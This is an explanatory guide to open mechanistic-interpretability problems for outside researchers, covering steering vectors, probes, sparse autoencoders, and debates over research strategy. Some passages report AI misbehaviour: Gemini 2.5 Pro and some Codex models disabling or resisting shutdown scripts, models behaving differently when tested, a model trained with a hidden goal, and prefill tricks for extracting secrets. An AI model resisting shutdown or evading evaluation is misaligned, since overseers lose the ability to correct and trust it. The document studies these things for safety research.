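# Open research questions in mechanistic interpretability for outside contributors

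## Steering vectors, probes and features, and what an outsider can run

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Engineers design how a language model learns, but they don't write the computations it ends up with, and nobody can simply read these off the billions of numbers that training produces. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because a model can pass all of its developer's behavioural tests and still misbehave in a situation they did not cover. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

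Some of the field's unsolved problems need the staff, money and unreleased models of a frontier laboratory such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but many can be studied without them. An outside contributor (a researcher not employed by a frontier laboratory or interpretability company, such as a student, an academic or a self-funded person) can work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose internal states anyone can read and change. For example, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from Tübingen, Braun (2025) tested one method on 36 sets of two-choice questions, using one open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was then almost two years old.

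Most work of this kind uses steering vectors, probes or sparse autoencoders. All of them start from the same object, the activation.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 entries.

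Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, so that for layer $\ell$, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

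If we apply this formula from the first layer upwards, the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the earlier modules have written. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of it as a shared channel that every module reads from and adds to. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. Because the stream is a sum, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 reaches every later layer in the same way as the output of the model's own modules.

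The idea that a property such as politeness might correspond to a direction in this space is older than the transformer. Word2Vec (2013) gave each word one fixed vector, and analogies between words could be expressed as vector arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But a fixed vector can't reflect context. In Braun's example, a speaker is called an idiot as a joke, and the word has the same vector as it would in an insult. A transformer's activations depend on the surrounding text, so they can in principle distinguish the two cases.

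A feature is a property that the model represents internally. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, such that adding $\phi$ to an activation $h$ makes the property stronger in the output, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts work this way, from a weak one, on which only some do. The evidence favours the weak version. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. It is therefore a working assumption that a property such as politeness has a direction, and each method below tests this assumption in a different way.

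### Adding a direction: the steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The usual method starts from contrastive pairs, which are two inputs or completions that differ in the behaviour of interest. For rudeness, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) provides a pair of system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. One describes a "sharp-tongued, condescending assistant" that mocks the user's reasoning, and the other describes an assistant that corrects mistakes without ridicule. The rude prompt also includes an instruction to give the requested information. If the rude answers were also useless, the resulting vector would mix rudeness with unhelpfulness, and an experimenter couldn't tell which had changed the model's behaviour.

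The experimenter puts the same questions to the model under both prompts and records the residual stream at one layer. Let $D^+$ be the set of rude responses, $D^-$ the set of polite ones, and $h_\ell(x)$ the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of response $x$. The steering vector is the difference between the two means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h_\ell(x).$$

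Later, with no instruction about manners in the prompt, the experimenter replaces each activation at that layer by

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell,$$

where the strength coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards politeness.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran this procedure at Emory University for 53 traits in two open-weight models, with steering strengths from 0 to 2.5. A separate language model scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. In Qwen3-8B, the impoliteness vector raised the impoliteness score by an average of 40.78 points across the layers they tried, the second-largest gain of all the traits. The respectfulness vector lowered its score by 1.62 points. The model is respectful by default, so the score had little room to rise.

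Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 40.78-point effect. For the traits whose individual scores Zeng and colleagues kept, the scores at the highest strength had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With some 200 responses per setting, that gives a standard error of little more than one point, if the responses are treated as independent. It is less clear whether this particular direction matters, because a large push in any direction may disturb a model, and a disturbed model may read as curt or hostile. Two controls address this: a random vector of the same length, and a vector computed after shuffling the rude and polite labels. Zeng and colleagues list both among the checks they did not run.

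A group at EPFL in Lausanne did run them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied impoliteness and three other traits in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose makers have published checkpoints from the whole course of its training. They generated 100 responses per trait (20 prompts in five phrasings), kept only those that a judge model found both coherent and in character, and tested the vectors on 20 fresh prompts. They also changed the steering formula:

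$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert},$$

with $\mu_\ell$ the typical length of an activation at that layer. The coefficient $c$ is now a fraction of the activation's own size, which makes strengths comparable between checkpoints. The plain $\alpha$ does not, because a longer $v_\ell$ gives a bigger push at the same setting.

Researchers extracted working vectors after as little as 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Quite different directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, so finding a vector that makes a model rude doesn't show that it is the only direction for rudeness. The vectors for "impolite"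 and "evil" also moved in parallel over training, which suggests that they share some content. Braun also found that steering works well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Researchers have several competing measures of steerability, the change in behaviour per unit of steering strength.

### Reading a direction: the linear probe

A steering vector changes what the model does. A probe leaves the model alone and tries to read a property off its activations. In the simplest case it is a logistic classifier with a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$:

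$$p(\text{rude}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels $y$ (1 for rude, 0 for polite) to minimise the average of $-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, a penalty that grows steeply as the probe's probability for the wrong label approaches 1. Training changes only these 4,097 numbers and leaves the language model as it was.

Most of the trouble comes from the labels. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) contains a politeness rubric that would work here. A rater scores a request from −2 (very impolite) to +2 (very polite) by how it would sound to a typical recipient. Scores of at least 0.75 count as polite, scores below −0.75 as impolite, and the rest as neutral. The rubric lists thanks, apologies and hedged phrasing among the polite cues, and bare commands and blame among the impolite ones. The effect of "please" depends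 on its position, since it softens a request in mid-sentence but can make a command sound sharper at the start.

A probe may also reach high accuracy by learning only to spot these cues, such as "thanks" and "sorry", and would then label smoothly worded contempt as polite. Two easy checks help narrow down what the probe has learned. One is to test it on examples where the cue words suggest the wrong label. The other, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, which means training a second probe on the same inputs with random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy may come more from its ability to fit arbitrary labels than from anything in the activations. They also advise keeping the probe simple, because a large nonlinear probe can construct a property that the model itself never represented.

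The weight vector $w$ is also a direction, so one can steer with it, but it may differ from $v_\ell$. The difference of means points from the mean of the polite activations to the mean of the rude ones. A logistic probe may learn a different direction if that separates the examples better, which can make $w$ better for detection but worse for steering.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

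Both methods so far require the researcher to name the property in advance. A list of whatever features the model has would remove that requirement, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to get one by looking at individual entries of an activation or individual neurons in an MLP.

The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a flat plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a model can fit three features into it at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active with strength 1, the projection onto each of the others is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$. This false reading is negative, so a threshold at zero removes it, as long as only one feature is active at a time. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine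 of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a model can represent many times 4,096 features with little interference, provided that few are active at once. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a model has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

If the hypothesis is right, one might recover the features by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

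$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and column $j$ of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the entries of $z$, charges the network for every latent it switches on, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Researchers usually hold each column of $W_d$ at length 1. Without that rule the network could cheat by shrinking all the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate, which lowers the charge and makes nothing sparser. The charge has a side effect even so, in that it pulls down the values of latents that ought to be on. One popular variant therefore drops it and keeps only the $k$ largest latents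 for each activation, commonly between 32 and 150.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares this method with the steering vector. The difference of means starts from a behaviour and yields one direction, while the autoencoder starts from many unlabelled activations and yields tens of thousands of directions, which somebody then has to interpret. To continue the example, a researcher would pass the rude and polite responses through the encoder, rank the latents by how much their average values differ between the two sets, and read the texts on which the top latents are most active. These might include a single latent for condescension, separate ones for insults, impatience and sarcasm, or one that tracks exclamation marks. The loss function does not require any latent to match a human idea of rudeness, and it is an open question whether latents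 match features of the model at all.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

If a probe detects rudeness at layer 20 with 98% accuracy, the activations there contain information that distinguishes rude text from polite text. But the model may not use that information when it chooses its next word. It may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later layers.

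To find out, the researcher has to intervene. One way is to delete the probe's direction from the activation, a technique with the name of amnesic probing:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

After this step, the probe can no longer detect the deleted information. If the model now answers civilly under the rude system prompt, that information contributed to the rudeness. If it still insults the user, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or the deletion may have been incomplete.

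Steering is also an intervention, but it tests something different from deletion. If adding $v_\ell$ makes a model rude, the direction is *sufficient* to cause rudeness, while deleting it tests whether it is *necessary*. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary, and Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector may work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use for that behaviour. Claims such as "the model represents rudeness here" often conflate the two, and much of the useful work open to outsiders is running whichever test an earlier paper left out.

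### What modest resources will run

The limiting quantity is usually memory on the graphics processor (GPU). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the sums are short.

| What has to fit | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Activations of one million tokens at one layer | 1 million × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8.2 GB |
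| One averaged activation per layer for 100 responses, 32 layers | 100 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 26 MB |
| Training an SAE with 65,536 latents | 537 million parameters × 16 bytes | 8.6 GB |

The last line allows 16 bytes per parameter because training at 32 bits stores a gradient and two running averages alongside each weight. Training a whole 8-billion-parameter model this way would take 128 GB, so outsiders who want to change a model's behaviour with further training generally train a small add-on to the weights instead.

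An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer card with 24 GB, with some room for the text it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card with 80 GB, holds it easily, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs two of them. Computing a steering vector or a probe from averaged activations is trivial once the model has produced its responses. Training an autoencoder takes more resources. A hundred million tokens of activations would fill 820 GB for a single layer, so people generate them in batches and discard them after use, or download a dictionary that someone has already trained. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the autoencoder that span all the layers of a model, takes thousands of GPU-hours for a nine-billion-parameter model, which is beyond most private budgets.

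GPU-hours are a steadier measure of compute than money, since rental prices differ between providers and change from month to month. In the Emory study, the full sweep of layers and strengths for one trait in Qwen3-8B took 9.6 hours on one H100. The sweep therefore costs 9.6 times the card's hourly price for one trait, and about 509 times that price for all 53.

Even with funding, outsiders cannot get the weights of closed models. Commercial interfaces return text and at most a few token probabilities, so none of the methods above will run on these models. Outsiders also lack training transcripts, which record what a model wrote during reinforcement learning and how its answers scored, and deployment logs, which show what users ask and what the model replies. Some public resources are partial substitutes. OLMo's checkpoints let anyone study how a trait develops, and collections of conversations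 such as WildChat show some kinds of real use. For the most part, though, only the company that owns a particular commercial model can investigate why it flatters its users.

### Three tests of a tractable problem

An outsider choosing a project can first check whether some open model shows the phenomenon, as Qwen3-8B does for rudeness. A phenomenon missing from one open model may well be present in a related one. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model refused to write the evil examples, so the researchers had nothing to average. They instead took the vector from a publicly available variant that someone had trained to be less scrupulous. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to about 62 out of 100 at the best layer.

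A study should also include a baseline, the simplest rival method that a new one has to beat. The baseline for making a model rude is asking it to be rude. For detecting rudeness, it might be a classifier that uses only the words, or a second model that reads the text and judges whether it is rude. Without this comparison, a reader who sees a score of 40 points or an accuracy of 98% can hardly tell whether looking inside the model was worth the effort.

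Finally, some possible result must be able to prove the idea wrong. "This model has no mechanism for contempt" is a poor candidate, since a search that covers a third of the computation can't rule one out in the rest. "This vector makes the model rude because of its direction" is a good candidate because it can be tested against random vectors of the same length. The sweep in the Emory study took 9.6 hours for about 30 combinations of layer and strength, or roughly 19 minutes each. At that rate, testing twenty random vectors at one layer and one strength would take a little over six hours on one H100. If direction didn't matter, the real vector would have a one in 21 chance of beating all twenty. If several of the random vectors made the model just as rude, the claim would be wrong.

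## Published lists of open problems and the dispute over which to choose

Since 2022, researchers have published several lists of open problems to help outsiders decide which studies are worth running. Some of the advice in them lasted less than a year, and in December 2025 a new recommendation from one influential team started an argument about how to choose a problem.

### Four lists and what became of them

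Neel Nanda, who now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2022 for people new to the field. He graded the problems by difficulty, from A problems, which a beginner with some preparation might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D problems, which were ambitious ideas that somebody still had to turn into projects. Many concerned circuits (groups of components that together carry out one computation) in networks small enough to study by hand. For example, Nanda asked why a small model trained to add five-digit numbers learns each digit in a separate sudden jump. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, deleting a certain important attention head causes a later head to take over, and he asked whether other kinds of head also have backups.

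In July 2024 Nanda added a note calling the list fairly out of date. For example, he noted that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas of the field.

In January 2025, some thirty researchers from 18 organisations published the next list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that the safety organisation Apollo Research put together for the funder Schmidt Sciences. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the field's methods into two kinds. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start from a human concept, such as politeness, and look for the parts that correspond to it. Sparse autoencoders and other ways of splitting up a network lack a solid theory of what the right parts would be, while the probes used in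 concept-based work detect correlations, not causes. The review also covers applications, such as predicting how a model will act in new situations, and questions of policy. Its problems are research programmes for a whole field, without difficulty grades or time estimates, so outside contributors have to define their own projects within them.

A month later, Nanda (2025) wrote *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* for people applying to work under him in MATS, a mentoring programme. He now put reasoning models first, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He was also less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, less than seven months after regretting their absence from his old list. He still wanted work on whether people's explanations of latents are correct, because the standard automatic scores for these explanations were worryingly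 high even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. He also wanted projects that use interpretability to outperform methods that don't look inside the model, on tasks that can be defined without mentioning interpretability.

Nanda kept superposition on his lists but changed the question. In 2022 he asked how models use it, and in 2025 he asked whether it is real. He put a few questions of this kind, such as whether models think in concepts at all, under a heading for things he had no idea how to research.

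The survey by Barez and colleagues ends with seven open problems, most of them about what would count as an answer. For instance, several descriptions of a mechanism may fit the same experiments, and nobody has settled whether to expect a single correct one. Sparse autoencoders are another source of doubt, because an autoencoder stands in for part of the model but can produce the same output through a different computation. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception in the autoencoder therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

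Barez and colleagues also list more practical items, such as benchmarks built from synthetic tasks whose circuits are known in advance, and tests of whether findings about ordinary transformers hold for other designs. One such design is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small MLPs. Changing an activation may cause later routers to pick different experts, which mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the new routing. An outsider could try to separate the two effects on an open-weight model by repeating the intervention with the later routing held fixed.

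### Whether a project should start from a goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team called on other researchers who shared its goals, in universities and companies, to make the same change.

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to turn out well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It therefore argues that a project should begin with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal towards that outcome. The researcher then picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress towards the North Star. For example, if the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, a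 proxy task is to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested, as a group at Anthropic did by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes on AI alignment, criticized this starting point in the comments on the post. He thinks reasoning about impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

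Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo then distinguished scientific attempts to make models safe, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering attempts, and both from work that helps mainly by persuading politicians. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would begin as engineering and turn into persuasion. For example, stopping models from acting differently when tested could help to fix them, but it could also end up producing better evidence for lawmakers. He also thought engineering work could easily do harm, so any benefit would depend on luck. Shah accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expected engineering work to reduce risk substantially on balance.

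Another participant pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. This is a fair objection to treating curiosity as harmless, but it doesn't show that curiosity is a poor way to make discoveries.

Neither side has much evidence about research strategy. Newton and Darwin are well-known successes, but nobody has counted the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs and says that some of the field should do it. But it believes that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, though it admits that the balance is hard to judge. For an outsider, the length of the project probably matters more than the philosophy. A doctoral student can spend a year on a question with no obvious use, but eight weeks of rented computing time is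 usually too short for one.

### Proxy tasks and the danger of chasing a score

The team's case for proxy tasks rests largely on its own experience. For much of 2024, it judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant for the method's usefulness. The team learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing.

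The worry is that a score can improve without understanding improving. Ngo thinks this has happened before. He says that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered measurable gains. He admits that such a story is easy to fit to events afterwards.

The team acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark full of these admissions but miss any model that lies without making one. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks and replace those that stop tracking the goal. It also points out that a proxy task can test understanding. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should stop the refusals, which researchers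 can check by experiment.

But a task designed to test understanding may not test it. In one experiment that the team admires, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. The searchers had documents that included a few obviously suspicious ones from the training, and some of the winning solutions amounted to a clever text search. Someone repeating this experiment could withhold the documents and see which methods still succeed. The project would need few resources and give a clear result, and either outcome would answer part of Ngo's worry about this task.

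A harder problem is the lack of a common measure for comparing methods. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers compare autoencoders by reconstruction, sparsity or the quality of their latents, and compare circuit-finding methods by coverage, faithfulness or speed. A group can show that its method beats a baseline on a proxy task it picked itself, but a second group with a different task can't tell from that result which method to use.

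### Simple methods and two-week explorations

Google DeepMind's team advises trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals. Its best illustration concerns models that resist shutdown. A model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down once it asked for the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to let the shutdown happen.

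The DeepMind researchers read Gemini's chain of thought, which suggested that the model resisted shutdown because it was confused, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Its instructions conflicted, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so they never needed to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction. Those models are closed, so the DeepMind team could not examine their activations.

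The DeepMind team allows exploration without a proxy task but sets a time limit, aiming to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. The researcher should then find a task on which the new insight helps, or move on. Anyone who wants more time should set another limit and extend only once. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic works more freely, following its curiosity and using tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team calls that group unusually successful but doubts that most readers can copy it.

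The team also advises explorers to start in settings that resemble future systems. It excludes toy models, GPT-2 Small and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known property) unless the researcher can make a strong case for them, because they may have quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. This rule excludes much of the 2022 list and much of the work outsiders can afford.

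One commenter argued that the rule is wrong about model organisms. A simple way to extract a secret from a model is to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. This may work today only because models haven't learned to resist it, so a model organism trained to resist it could be a better guide to future models than an ordinary current model. One of the post's authors agreed that model organisms are useful for testing a narrow phenomenon like this, but doubted that exploring them freely would lead to discoveries that generalise. An outsider can do the narrower kind of project, since training a small add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model is cheap, but needs a specific prediction about future models before training starts.

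### How much understanding is enough

The team's last premise is that partial understanding is enough to be useful, and the team doubts that complete understanding is possible. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models compensate for deleted parts, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Long reasoning and outside tools make the computation far more complex. The team thinks a network has some understandable structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb.

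The main argument on the other side, from Sharkey and colleagues, is that models may solve problems in ways people would not think to look for. A small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, turned out to use Fourier transforms, and the researchers understood this only in retrospect. Probes and steering vectors would not have found it, because they need a concept named in advance. Barez and colleagues add that dangerous behaviour may come from the mechanisms that nobody has explained.

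In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind's team responds by proposing a more limited aim, "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security hole into important code, investigators need only enough evidence to decide whether it was scheming or confused on that occasion, and can leave the rest of the network unexplained. The team concedes that this is an easier problem. The approach does not address what to do about a model that seems well behaved but could be deceiving people.

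Barez and colleagues also report a more practical objection, that waiting for full understanding before releasing a system would delay its benefits and the feedback from real use. This counts against making understanding a condition of release, but researchers can study a network completely without delaying its release.

The remaining disagreement is about when the benefits arrive. The DeepMind team would welcome a complicated method from the reverse-engineering camp if it performed best on an important proxy task. That test is reasonable if partial progress brings partial benefits, but it would reject a correct approach for years if most of the benefit comes only when the understanding is nearly complete. The failures of autoencoders on practical tasks don't settle this, because the approach could be either wrong or unfinished.

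### Which recommended areas need only open models

The companion post recommends eleven research areas. The team did not sort them by the access they require, but its examples settle most cases.

| Area | Typical work | Do open models suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model biology | Explaining what drove a particular behaviour | Mostly; some researchers have released models that keep a secret, for others to practise on |
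| Directing training | Removing or adding a concept's direction during training, to change what a model learns | Yes |
| Monitoring | Cheap probes for misuse or deception | For building and testing them; false-alarm rates in real use need company data |
| Reasoning models | Finding the steps that matter in a long chain of thought | Yes |
| Automation | Agents that use interpretability tools; models that describe activations in words | Yes, though the agent may be a closed model |
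| AI psychology | Studying whether models have something like deliberate thought | Partly; the strongest models are closed |
| Proxy tasks | Building model organisms and finding flaws in existing ones | Yes |
| Unusual behaviours | Searching transcripts for odd conduct | Partly; the team searched training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders lack |
| Data-centric work | Finding patterns in large collections of text | Yes, even for the output of closed models |
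| Model diffing | Comparing a model before and after further training | Yes, if both versions are public |
| Applied work | Tools that people outside the field choose to use | Partly; it needs users as well as models |

Data-centric work lets outsiders study closed models without access to their weights. In one project, researchers collected answers from xAI's Grok-4 and other frontier models, ran the text through an open model, and analyzed the resulting activations with sparse autoencoders. They found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious.

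Google DeepMind considers the interpretability of reasoning models extremely neglected. With most interpretability methods, researchers study a single pass through the network. A model with 50 layers performs about 100 sequential steps in one pass, but about 100,000 while it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model also picks each token partly at random, so researchers can't trace an answer back through the chain with the usual gradient-based tools.

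One alternative is to treat each sentence as a step and measure its effect by resampling. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the sentences of a chain of thought. The importance of sentence $i$ is

$$I_i = P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

To estimate it, the researcher lets the model continue 100 times from just before sentence $s_i$ and 100 times from just after it, then compares the shares of correct answers. The continuations from the earlier point replace $s_i$ with another sentence, so the difference measures the effect of $s_i$ relative to what the model would usually have written there.

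With 100 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference can reach $\sqrt{2\times 0.25/100}$, or about 7 percentage points, so an effect smaller than about 14 points could be noise. A chain of 50 sentences has 51 such points and needs 5,100 continuations, which is practical for a small open model. In February 2025 Nanda suggested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as a tractable starting point.

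### How AI research agents change the choice

Nanda's 2022 grades measured difficulty by how many days or weeks a person would need. Much of that time went into writing code, running it with many settings and fixing mistakes. Where an AI agent can do this work, the grades are a poor guide to which problems are hard. Google DeepMind's team already lists investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out among the field's successes, and in a companion post it recommends further work on agents that use interpretability tools.

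This complicates the advice about proxy tasks. A task with an automatic score suits an agent, which can try hundreds of variations and keep the best. That gives an advantage to whoever can pay for the most agents, rarely an outsider. The more variations an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Outsiders may therefore do better to build tasks and look for their flaws than to compete for the top score on existing ones. Questions without an agreed measure, such as whether a latent corresponds to anything in the model, also become more attractive, though they are harder for a beginner to finish.

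Someone has to check the explanations that agents produce. Model organisms help because their makers know the right answer. Nanda's remark about random transformers suggests another check. An outsider could give an agent latents from a trained model and an untrained one, without saying which is which, and ask it to explain both. If the agent's explanations were equally confident and detailed for the two models, its confidence would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

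## Can we predict when a steering vector will work?

A steering vector that makes a model ruder on average may do nothing on a particular prompt, or may make the answer more polite. Anyone who wants to rely on steering needs to know where it will fail, preferably before generating thousands of responses. Since 2024, researchers have looked for measurements of a model's activations that predict these failures. Three of the four main studies needed only one GPU.

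### Steerability as a slope

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect of steering prompt by prompt. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For example, one dataset tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Before the model answers "A" or "B", it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. The propensity for the behaviour on question $x$ is the difference between two of these scores,

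$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-),$$

where $y^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ the letter of the other answer.

The researchers steered the model at seven strengths $\alpha$, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They averaged the propensity over the test questions at each strength and fitted a straight line through the seven averages. Steerability is the slope of this line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is simply

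$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \alpha_k\, \bar m(\alpha_k),$$

where 7 happens to be the sum of the squared strengths as well as their number. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the behaviour-matching answer by about 2.7. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

The same calculation gives a slope for each question, and the overall slope is their average. If 60% of the questions have a slope of 3 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is a respectable 1.4, even though steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that 40%. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. In many of the datasets where steering worked poorly, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

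The answer format explained part of the variation between questions. The researchers had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector should not have contained a preference for "A" or "B". Even so, it moved the model more easily towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Correcting for the model's initial preference for a letter does not remove this bias, which affects how far the answer moves. In some datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

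Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat differ in size, design and training data, but datasets that were easier to steer in one tended to be easier to steer in the other (the rank correlation was 0.77). Repeating the search for the best layer on the worst datasets nearly always gave the same layer as before. These results suggest that the failures have something to do with the behaviours, or with the questions that represent them.

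### Agreement between the examples

In a thesis submitted in 2025 and posted online in 2026, Braun looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 contrastive pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. At a strength of 1, steering lowered the propensity for the target behaviour on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

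Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations of pair $i$. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. The first of Braun's two predictors, directional agreement, is their mean cosine similarity with that average:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and one behaviour gave the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). Their average is (2, 0). Each difference has a length of 2.01, so its cosine with the average is 2/2.01, or 0.995. A second behaviour gives (2, 4) and (2, −4). The average is again (2, 0), but each difference has a length of 4.47, so the cosine is only 0.447.

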